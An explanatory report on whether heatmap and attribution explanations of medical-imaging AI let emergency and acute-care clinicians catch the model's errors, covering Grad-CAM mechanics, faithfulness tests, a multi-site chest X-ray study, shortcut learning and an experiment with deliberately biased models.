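# Can Physicians Verify AI Explanations Under Time Pressure? Heatmaps and Human Oversight in Acute Care

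## What a heatmap explanation shows and what checking it involves

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that analyse medical scans produce a label naming a suspected abnormality and a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions important to the system's output. Suppose an emergency physician opens the chest X-ray of a man who became short of breath after a fall. The AI label is "pneumothorax", meaning air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A red patch covers the top of the right lung. If the label is right and the man is getting worse, the physician may have to put a drain through his chest wall within minutes. But a drain placed because of a wrong label would injure him needlessly and delay treatment of the real cause of his breathlessness.

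Researchers often justify the red patch as a safeguard. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) states that an explanation lets users verify AI decisions and find possible errors by judging how plausible the explanation is. Verification in this sense means using the explanation and the patient's data to judge whether the AI output is right before acting on it. How much a red patch can help depends on how the software produced it.

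### How Grad-CAM turns a prediction into colours

Some heatmaps are attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which software computes from the model to estimate which parts of the input influenced its output. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It applies to convolutional neural networks, image models that slide small pattern detectors across a picture, layer after layer. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map covers one kind of pattern, and a high number means that the pattern is strongly present in that part of the picture. The rest of the network combines the maps into one score for each possible label.

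To make a map for "pneumothorax", the software goes through these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the pneumothorax score for every cell of every feature map, that is, how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight per feature map.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
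4. It sets negative values to zero, because they count against the label.
5. It enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and turns the numbers into colours.

In symbols, with $y$ for the score of the label, $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

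Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight from step 2, $L$ is the finished map before enlargement, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

For example, a network might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The gradients in feature map 1 are 0, 4, 2 and 2, so its weight is their average, 8 ÷ 4 = 2. Those in feature map 2 are 0, −2, −1 and −1, so its weight is −4 ÷ 4 = −1. The top left cell has a value of 4 in map 1 and 1 in map 2, so its heatmap value is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7.

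| Cell | Map 1: value (gradient) | Map 2: value (gradient) | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value | Real contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 (0) | 1 (0) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 (4) | 0 (−2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Bottom left | 0 (2) | 3 (−1) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Bottom right | 1 (2) | 1 (−1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the network ends in the simplest way, with a single layer that multiplies each cell's value by its own fixed number and adds up the results. Each cell's gradient is then that fixed number, and its contribution to the score is its value times its gradient. Grad-CAM colours the top left cell the deepest red even though it contributed nothing to the score, and gives a paler colour to the top right cell, which contributed the most.

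Averaging the gradients in step 2 causes the mismatch. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. They applied both methods to the same model and chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM showed that the model had used the lungs, while Grad-CAM wrongly suggested that it had used the heart and the body wall. A physician who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap would have had reason to distrust the model, even though it was using the right organ.

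The flaw does not affect every network. Standard versions of two popular designs, ResNet and DenseNet, average each feature map before the final layer. All the cells in a feature map therefore have the same gradient, and the two methods give identical heatmaps. Neither method comes with a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers. The physician cannot tell from a heatmap's colours which kind of network produced it.

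The heatmap is enlarged from a coarse grid, which had 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe. Over a chest image 35 centimetres wide, each cell covers 2.5 centimetres, which is wider than the rim of air in many small pneumothoraces. Software also usually rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so the strongest cell is deep red whether the score behind it was high or low, and a vivid patch does not show that the model was confident. In one demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network labelled it an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. They counted this as a strength, and it is one for locating animals, but it also means that a map can be well placed for a label to which the network gives almost no probability.

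### Finding overlays and bar charts

A red patch may also be a finding overlay, which is a heatmap, outline or box that marks where the system has located an abnormality, regardless of what the model used to decide. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognises a train by the tracks. An attribution map should colour the tracks, while a system for marking objects should colour the train. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes how some chest X-ray models learned to detect pneumothorax from the drains that doctors insert to treat it. A good attribution map for such a model would colour the drain, while a good finding overlay would colour the air.

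An attribution map and a detection overlay can look the same on screen, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Durak and colleagues, for example, use the term "saliency map" for a warm-coloured region that shows where an algorithm detected a lung nodule. The term is accurate only if the software computed the region from what influenced the model's output. A physician who mistakes a detection overlay for an attribution map will think it shows what the model based its answer on, when it shows only the answer and its location.

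In intensive care, much of the input is numerical, and the explanation is often a bar chart of the variables that influenced the prediction. A warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might come with a long bar for blood lactate and shorter ones for heart rate and temperature. A common way to compute the bars is SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory. It estimates each variable's effect across different combinations of variables and assigns the variable a share of the prediction. The bars are a form of attribution, like Grad-CAM's colours. A doctor can check whether the lactate value is correct and whether high lactate fits the patient's illness, but cannot directly see how the model used it.

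### What a clinician can judge by eye

When people ask whether an explanation is accurate, they may mean whether the AI output is right, whether the map is plausible, or whether the map is faithful. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a clinician would expect to see, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that language model researchers confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

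In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration apply the same distinction to medical devices, which the agency regulates. A plausible map for pneumonia covers the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it. A map that highlights patient information in the background of the image is implausible, but it may be entirely faithful to a bad classifier that uses that information to separate sick from healthy patients.

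For the man with the red patch, the physician can judge the heatmap's plausibility at a glance, because air rises in an upright chest and a pneumothorax would often show at the top of the lung. Checking whether the output is right takes longer. The physician has to find the thin line of the lung's edge, see that no lung markings continue beyond it, and compare that with the examination of the patient. The physician cannot check faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Durak and colleagues add that a plausible map looks exactly the same whether or not it is faithful.

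Researchers therefore test faithfulness by calculation. They can scramble the model's learned numbers and see whether the map changes, or cover parts of the image and see whether the model's score drops where the map is brightest. Selvaraju and colleagues ran the covering test on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and the drops in score, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, but still weak.

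In a comparison on photographs, the less faithful of two heatmap methods produced the more convincing maps. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on networks for which HiResCAM provably shows the locations the model used. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects slightly better (31.8% against 29.1% on one network), and for most kinds of object, crowd workers more often judged them better focused. The crowd workers were judging everyday photographs rather than scans, but a hospital that chose the method whose maps best matched the finding could easily end up with the less faithful one.

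The patient needs a correct output, and an overlay that marks a finding helps the physician check for one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare a useful explanation to a path drawn through a maze. Solving the maze is slow, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is quick. Similarly, when an overlay marks a suspected nodule, the physician can reread that spot and decide whether a nodule is there. This check is quicker than a full reading but not conclusive, because medical findings are less clear-cut than maze walls.

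Checking a marked area can confirm that disease is present, but an image without marks does not prove that the patient has no disease. If the system misses a pneumothorax, it may mark nothing, and the physician has to search the whole film unaided. Software can compute an attribution map for the label "normal", but normality has no particular location to inspect.

### The safeguard claim, step by step

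A heatmap could help protect patients even if it is not faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why with imagined software that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the model worked, yet users would make better decisions because odd-looking highlights would accompany wrong answers. Fok and Weld go further and argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the user verify the answer.

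Even a faithful map can fail to alert the physician to an error. The model may use the right region but misclassify what is there, for instance by treating a fold of skin as the edge of the lung. The highlighted patch is then where the physician expects it, but the label is wrong. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". They also describe the opposite case, a right answer with a bad explanation. A model that relies on chest drains will often be correct, since many patients with a drain still have a pneumothorax. A physician who rejects the label because the map highlights the drain may therefore reject a true finding.

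The claim that heatmaps let clinicians catch errors is therefore a chain, and each step has to hold for the same patient:

1. When the AI output is wrong, the error shows in the map.
2. The clinician looks at the map.
3. The clinician recognises what it shows as a sign of error.
4. The clinician overrides the advice while there is still time to treat the patient differently.

The success rates of the steps in such a chain multiply. If each of the four steps succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, to use an invented figure, clinicians would stop about 41% of the wrong outputs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Computational tests give reason to doubt the first step in particular. Legal duties of human oversight are nonetheless based on the assumption that a clinician's check can work.

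Clinicians have mostly told researchers how they feel about the maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Attribution maps tended to improve clinicians' perceptions of the system. The maps' relationship with clinicians' decisions was less clear, so a doctor may well find a map helpful and still miss the error it was meant to expose.

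### How much time there is

The fourth step of the chain depends on how much time is left, and time limits in acute care are tight. Guidelines recommend that a patient arriving at an emergency department with chest pain have an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and that a physician interpret it within 10 minutes of arrival, according to *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*. For suspected stroke, hospitals should complete the first brain scan within 25 minutes. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international sepsis guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends antibiotics within one hour of recognition when sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock. When sepsis is only possible but infection is likely, doctors have up to three hours, according to the guideline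 summary in the University of Maryland's *UMEM Educational Pearls*.

These limits cover the whole process, including the walk to the scanner and the call to the pharmacy. The physician has only a small part of that time, broken into short periods. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* cites an observational study in which emergency consultants performed 101 separate tasks an hour, or one every 36 seconds, many of them overlapping. Interruption counts vary widely, from 4.0 an hour in one time-motion study, *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*, to as many as 20 in a review cited in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. Several other studies put the figure near 10. Differences between hospitals, and in what observers count as an interruption, could explain some of the variation.

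The evidence on whether interruptions cause diagnostic errors is mixed. The three experiments in that last paper found no demonstrable effect on diagnostic reasoning. However, *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to make diagnostic errors in their final reports when they had been interrupted. It also cites work in which interrupted emergency physicians were no less accurate but took longer to reach a diagnosis, which is still a problem when the limit is 10 minutes.

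Looking at a heatmap seems to add little time. Lago and colleagues cite an image classification experiment in which ordinary heatmaps did not increase the time people took, whereas a more structured explanation increased it by 140% on average. Heatmaps may have added no time because people absorb them very quickly or because they barely use them.

### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means following wrong AI advice, as when the man has no pneumothorax but the physician inserts a drain because of the label. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when he has a pneumothorax but the physician dismisses the label because the patch looks odd. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, is only one cause of overreliance. A physician who studies the X-ray carefully but, like the AI, mistakes the skin fold for the edge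 of the lung has followed wrong advice without any automation bias.

Underreliance can be just as harmful in an emergency. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a Danish system that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. It recognised arrests faster than the dispatchers did and missed fewer. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not. The system gave no explanations, and Hildt thinks this may have made the dispatchers hesitate. The many false alerts are another possible reason, and no study has tested either.

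Both definitions depend on how a decision turned out, and Fok and Weld object to that. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is likely to do better than the human. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person who follows the system has acted sensibly even when it is wrong. The objection is especially relevant to experiments, where researchers often deliberately include more wrong advice than a working system would give. A participant who trusts the system by habit will therefore look worse than the same doctor would on an ordinary shift.

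For treatments that come in amounts, such as a dose or a volume of fluid, researchers use the weight of advice instead of yes-or-no counts. It is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. A doctor who plans to give 1,000 millilitres of fluid, sees an AI recommendation of 2,000 and settles on 1,250 has a weight of advice of (1,250 − 1,000) ÷ (2,000 − 1,000) = 0.25. The value is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. It measures only influence, so a weight of 1 is a good result if 2,000 millilitres was the right volume, but overreliance if it was too much.

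## Computational tests: do heatmaps reveal a model's errors?

A heatmap can alert a physician to a wrong output only if the maps for wrong outputs look different from the maps for right ones. Researchers can test this without clinicians by computing thousands of maps and comparing them with known diagnoses. In earlier tests, they examined easier questions, such as whether a map depends on the model at all and whether it marks the location of the disease.

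### Earlier tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution maps. A network with random weights has no learned information about its task, so its map should look quite different from the original. Grad-CAM's maps did change. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced almost the same maps as before. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training.

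When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights in several layers with random values, maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird. They therefore warned against judging maps by eye. On a chest X-ray, such a method could neatly trace the ribs and the edge of the lung regardless of what the model had used to make its prediction.

The test is useful, but its results depend on the images and the pass mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on purpose-built images, many containing several objects, and guided backpropagation passed. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on chest X-rays for pneumothorax and pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed there too, under a different pass mark.

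Arun and colleagues also measured how well each map covered the disease, on a scale where 1 means that it marked the whole finding and nothing else. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.404. The researchers also averaged the pneumothorax outlines in their training and validation images into one template, which was the same for every patient. This template scored 0.142. Of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM, only XRAI scored significantly higher. But XRAI failed the random-weights test, so the maps that best matched the disease were not reliably tied to what the model had learned.

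The researchers then trained the same network twice from different starting points and compared the two sets of pneumothorax maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the attribution methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643, while the outlining network scored 0.976. A hospital that installed a retrained version of its software could therefore see a different map for the same X-ray, even if the label did not change.

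Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) added a comparison with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven attribution methods, but its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often on average than the second group's chosen point, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

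The model could be accurate even when its heatmap was badly placed. It was excellent at detecting support devices (medical hardware visible on the film), but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that a misplaced map may come from a model that uses the wrong part of the image, a heatmap method that misrepresents a good model, or both. An observer who sees only the map cannot tell which of these has happened. Their "nightmare scenario" is that someone rejects a good model because of a bad map.

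These comparisons used only X-rays on which the finding was present, because a false alarm has no correct location to compare the map with. They therefore could not show whether a map looks different when the label is wrong. Tests at outside hospitals were also rare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies of AI for breast imaging, found two that had assessed explanations on outside data and none that had measured their effect on readers.

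### Testing for errors at three sites

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested directly whether heatmaps reveal a model's errors. The researchers trained two models, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and computes how they relate to one another.

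They tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. The Stanford and Hanoi labels came from the consensus of three or five radiologists, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model. A model flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

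To analyse so many maps, the researchers reduced each one to a number called anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total attribution that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Here, "the chest" means a region drawn around the lungs and heart with a small margin. If it covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is E = 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. Dividing by the area accounts for differences in how tightly hospitals frame the chest.

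Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at the training hospital.
2. Correct flags have more concentrated maps than wrong flags.
3. At a new hospital, adding enrichment to the model's own confidence makes it easier to detect wrong decisions.

They also checked where the maps peaked. On 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. Across all the annotated findings from Hanoi, DenseNet-121's rate was 32.7%. Its maps were very good at locating enlarged hearts, which are big and always in the same place, but almost never located thickening of the lung's lining. On the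 NIH images, the transformer's map never peaked on a pneumothorax.

The hypothesis about concentration held for DenseNet-121 in like-for-like comparisons. Its maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford, including pneumothorax, and for four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could use such shifts as a sign that its images differ from the training images, but the shifts do not show whether the model's outputs have become less reliable.

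The maps did badly on the other two hypotheses, which concern errors. For each measure, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is how far the model's score was above the threshold for a flag. The last column shows how much enrichment added to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image.

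| Model and site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance in five of the six rows, and confidence did better than enrichment in all six. The data rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to a detector set up at the training hospital.

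### Keeping half of the flags

The Hanoi results for DenseNet-121 show what these figures would mean in practice, and they are the most favourable to heatmaps. The model raised 1,160 flags, of which 656 were wrong. Suppose the hospital wants to show doctors only half of them. It could keep the 580 in which the model was most confident, or the 580 whose maps were most concentrated on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues give the false-flag rate for each choice, and the counts follow from it:

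| Flags kept | Wrong flags among them | False-flag rate | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 656 | 56.6% | 0 |
| 580 at random (expected) | 328 | 56.6% | 252 |
| 580 with highest enrichment | about 292 | 50.3% | about 216 |
| 580 with highest confidence | about 244 | 42.1% | about 168 |

Compared with choosing at random, sorting by enrichment removes about 36 more wrong flags, and sorting by confidence removes about 84 more. At the NIH, sorting by enrichment was slightly worse than choosing at random, with a false-flag rate of 64.8% against 63.6% for all flags. In Hanoi, sorting by confidence would also have removed a third of the 504 correct flags, and more than two in five of the remaining flags would still have been wrong.

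### The reversal between hospitals

In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated DenseNet-121 maps were more likely to be correct, but at the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, they were slightly more likely to be wrong. The error detector set up on NIH data therefore treated concentration as a sign of error, the opposite of the pattern in Hanoi, and adding enrichment made the detector worse there. When the researchers set it up again with local labels, it treated enrichment as a sign that a flag was correct, but adding enrichment still gave no clear improvement.

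Maps computed with two other methods, SHAP and LIME, shifted in the same direction, so the reversal did not come from Grad-CAM alone. SHAP was applied here to images instead of laboratory values. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score.

The mix of findings probably explains much of it. DenseNet-121's maps for an enlarged heart are usually concentrated, with a median enrichment of 1.94 at both the NIH and Hanoi. Its maps for hazy shadowing in the lung ("infiltration") are more spread out, with medians of 1.44 and 1.33 respectively. If a hospital's flags for an enlarged heart are mostly right and its flags for infiltration mostly wrong, high enrichment will seem to predict correctness when it only indicates which finding the model has flagged. Within single findings, enrichment predicted correctness at close to chance level at both sites. The noisy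 NIH labels may also have contributed, because some flags counted as wrong were probably real findings that the reports did not mention.

A doctor who learned at one hospital that neat heatmaps accompany correct labels could therefore be misled at another. The doctor would also be wrong to apply that rule to every finding.

### Findings that the models missed

The thresholds transferred less well from the NIH to Stanford than the models' ability to rank patients. At the NIH, DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of the X-rays with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs, a common emergency). At Stanford, it flagged only one of 121 such X-rays, and the transformer flagged none. DenseNet-121 still tended to give higher scores to Stanford patients with oedema than to those without it.

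Software can compute maps even for findings that score below the threshold. With DenseNet-121, the maps of missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than the maps of findings that were truly absent. This makes sense for near misses, where the model detected evidence in the lungs but not enough to flag the finding. The score already reflects most of this, since a near miss scores just below the threshold. After the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, adding enrichment improved detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. These were the clearest gains from the maps in the study, and a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to obtain them.

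### Why the map repeats the score

For DenseNet-121 and other networks that average each final feature map, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as a second opinion. Such a network computes its score $y$ in two steps. It averages the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, then multiplies each average by a fixed weight $w_k$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

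The order of addition makes no difference, so the weights can go inside the sum over cells:

$$y - b = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The cells of the grid $M$, called the class activation map, add up to $Z(y-b)$, so the map spreads the score, minus a constant, over the image. The gradient of the score with respect to every cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM's rescaled colours show the positive part of $M$.

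The two feature maps from the earlier Grad-CAM example can show this, if the network now averages each map and gives the averages weights of 2 and −1. Feature map 1 contains 4, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1.75. Feature map 2 contains 1, 0, 3 and 1, which average 1.25. Without the constant, the score is 2 × 1.75 − 1.25 = 2.25. The class activation map contains 7, 4, −3 and 1, which also average 2.25. Swapping the top left and bottom right values in both feature maps would move the deepest red to the opposite corner without changing the score.

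When a network gives a high score to a healthy lung, the map must contain strong evidence somewhere, because the score is the sum of that evidence. Similarly, the items on a bill add up to the total whether or not the customer ordered them, so itemising the bill does not show that the total is owed.

The map adds the location of the evidence, which could in principle reveal an error. Chapagai and colleagues' measure depends only on location, and for flagged findings it was almost unrelated to confidence. It still did not help reveal errors, because the evidence for a false alarm usually lay in the chest, just as it did for a true finding.

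The transformer does not average its feature maps in this way, so the identity does not apply to it, but enrichment was no more useful for it. The maps had some connection to the models, since both models passed a version of the random-weights test.

### What enrichment cannot measure

Enrichment is a crude summary of a heatmap. A patch on the left lung and a patch on the right lung can have the same enrichment, even if the suspected pneumothorax is on the right. A radiologist would notice the difference at once, and might also see that a patch follows a rib or a skin fold. The study included no readers, so it did not measure how often a person would catch errors this way. It also did not test other signals that software could use, such as the often large disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

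The models were research classifiers, and a current commercial product might make fewer errors or different ones. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 on a laptop's graphics processor, using X-rays reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. The outside sites also had few examples of some emergencies, with only 16 pneumothoraces at Stanford and 18 in Hanoi.

These results apply to attribution maps. A finding overlay from a network trained to outline disease would probably locate it more accurately, as Arun and colleagues' comparison suggests, but such a network also marks an area when it produces a false positive.

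### Shortcuts that a map can and cannot expose

Enrichment works best for detecting a model that relies on something outside the chest, such as a letter in the corner of the film. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but is not part of the disease. Relying on a chest drain to identify a pneumothorax is another example. A review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists detecting such artefacts among the clinical reasons for having explanations.

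Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how strong a shortcut can be in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have put a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time (counting ties as half).

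A network could easily learn to do the same. The researchers found that networks could identify the hospital from the image alone for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. Their pneumonia model, trained on both hospitals, ranked patients correctly 93.1% of the time on new images from those hospitals and 81.5% of the time on images from Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates could cause such a gap, they built training sets in which one hospital had ten times the rate of the other. Training on these sets instead of ones with equal rates improved the results at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

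Heatmaps only partly showed how the networks recognised the hospital. Some of the evidence was in the letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right. But many other parts of the image also contributed, and the letters stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average from each map. When the scanner or image processing leaves a trace across the whole picture, no single area will look unusual.

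Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in the training data. They trained models to judge age from hand X-rays and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to other images and checked that the answer changed to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases. They trained other models on images with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

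They tested four attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, with these results:

- When the tag was in the image, the maps of the model that relied on it highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.
- The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw a coloured tag could wrongly conclude that the model depended on it.
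- When the tag was not in the image, the map had no tag to highlight, and the researchers concluded that it gave no usable warning.
- No method reliably exposed the blurred background.

The third result is open to some dispute, because with three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps of untagged images were only weakly similar to those of a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But both approaches compare a faulty model's maps with a sound model's, and a physician has only the map from the installed model.

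Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend models that identified dog breeds. Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts failed to reject the faulty models reliably with any type of explanation. Even informed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they had attribution maps. They rejected it, with a median of 2, only when given a method that measures the influence of a named feature, such as the tag. Participants judged a whole model without time pressure, and they were not clinicians looking at a patient's scan.

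Heatmaps have helped researchers expose shortcuts when auditing models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the maps highlighted left and right markers and the corners of the image, sometimes along with the lungs. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers had already seen performance drop on new datasets before they used the maps. To identify the shortcuts, they combined the maps with software that transformed the X-rays and with edits made by hand, which a physician cannot do while a patient waits.

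## Experiments on acute scans with AI advice that is sometimes wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice a model's shortcut while diagnosing a patient. They deliberately built faulty models and gave some participants heatmaps that exposed the fault.

### Heatmaps that pointed away from the lungs

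The participants were 457 physician assistants, nurse practitioners and hospitalists (doctors who specialise in the care of inpatients) from 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure. The treatment depends on the cause, since doctors usually treat pneumonia with antibiotics and heart failure with drugs that remove fluid.

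Each clinician judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. In three of those six, the AI ratings came from a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and in the other three they came from a biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist.

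The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that researchers trained to predict a patient's age and then presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. It therefore gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its attribution heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. In one example, they highlighted the collar bones, ribs and spine of a patient without pneumonia. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of the lung.

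The maps therefore looked different when the output was wrong, which computational tests suggest is often not the case. If clinicians could use a heatmap to catch an error, these cases should have been among the easiest. The table gives the accuracy in each group and the change from baseline in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data).

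| AI ratings | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9; 0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4% (+4.4; 2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3; −15.5 to −7.2) | 63.9% (−9.1; −13.2 to −4.9) |

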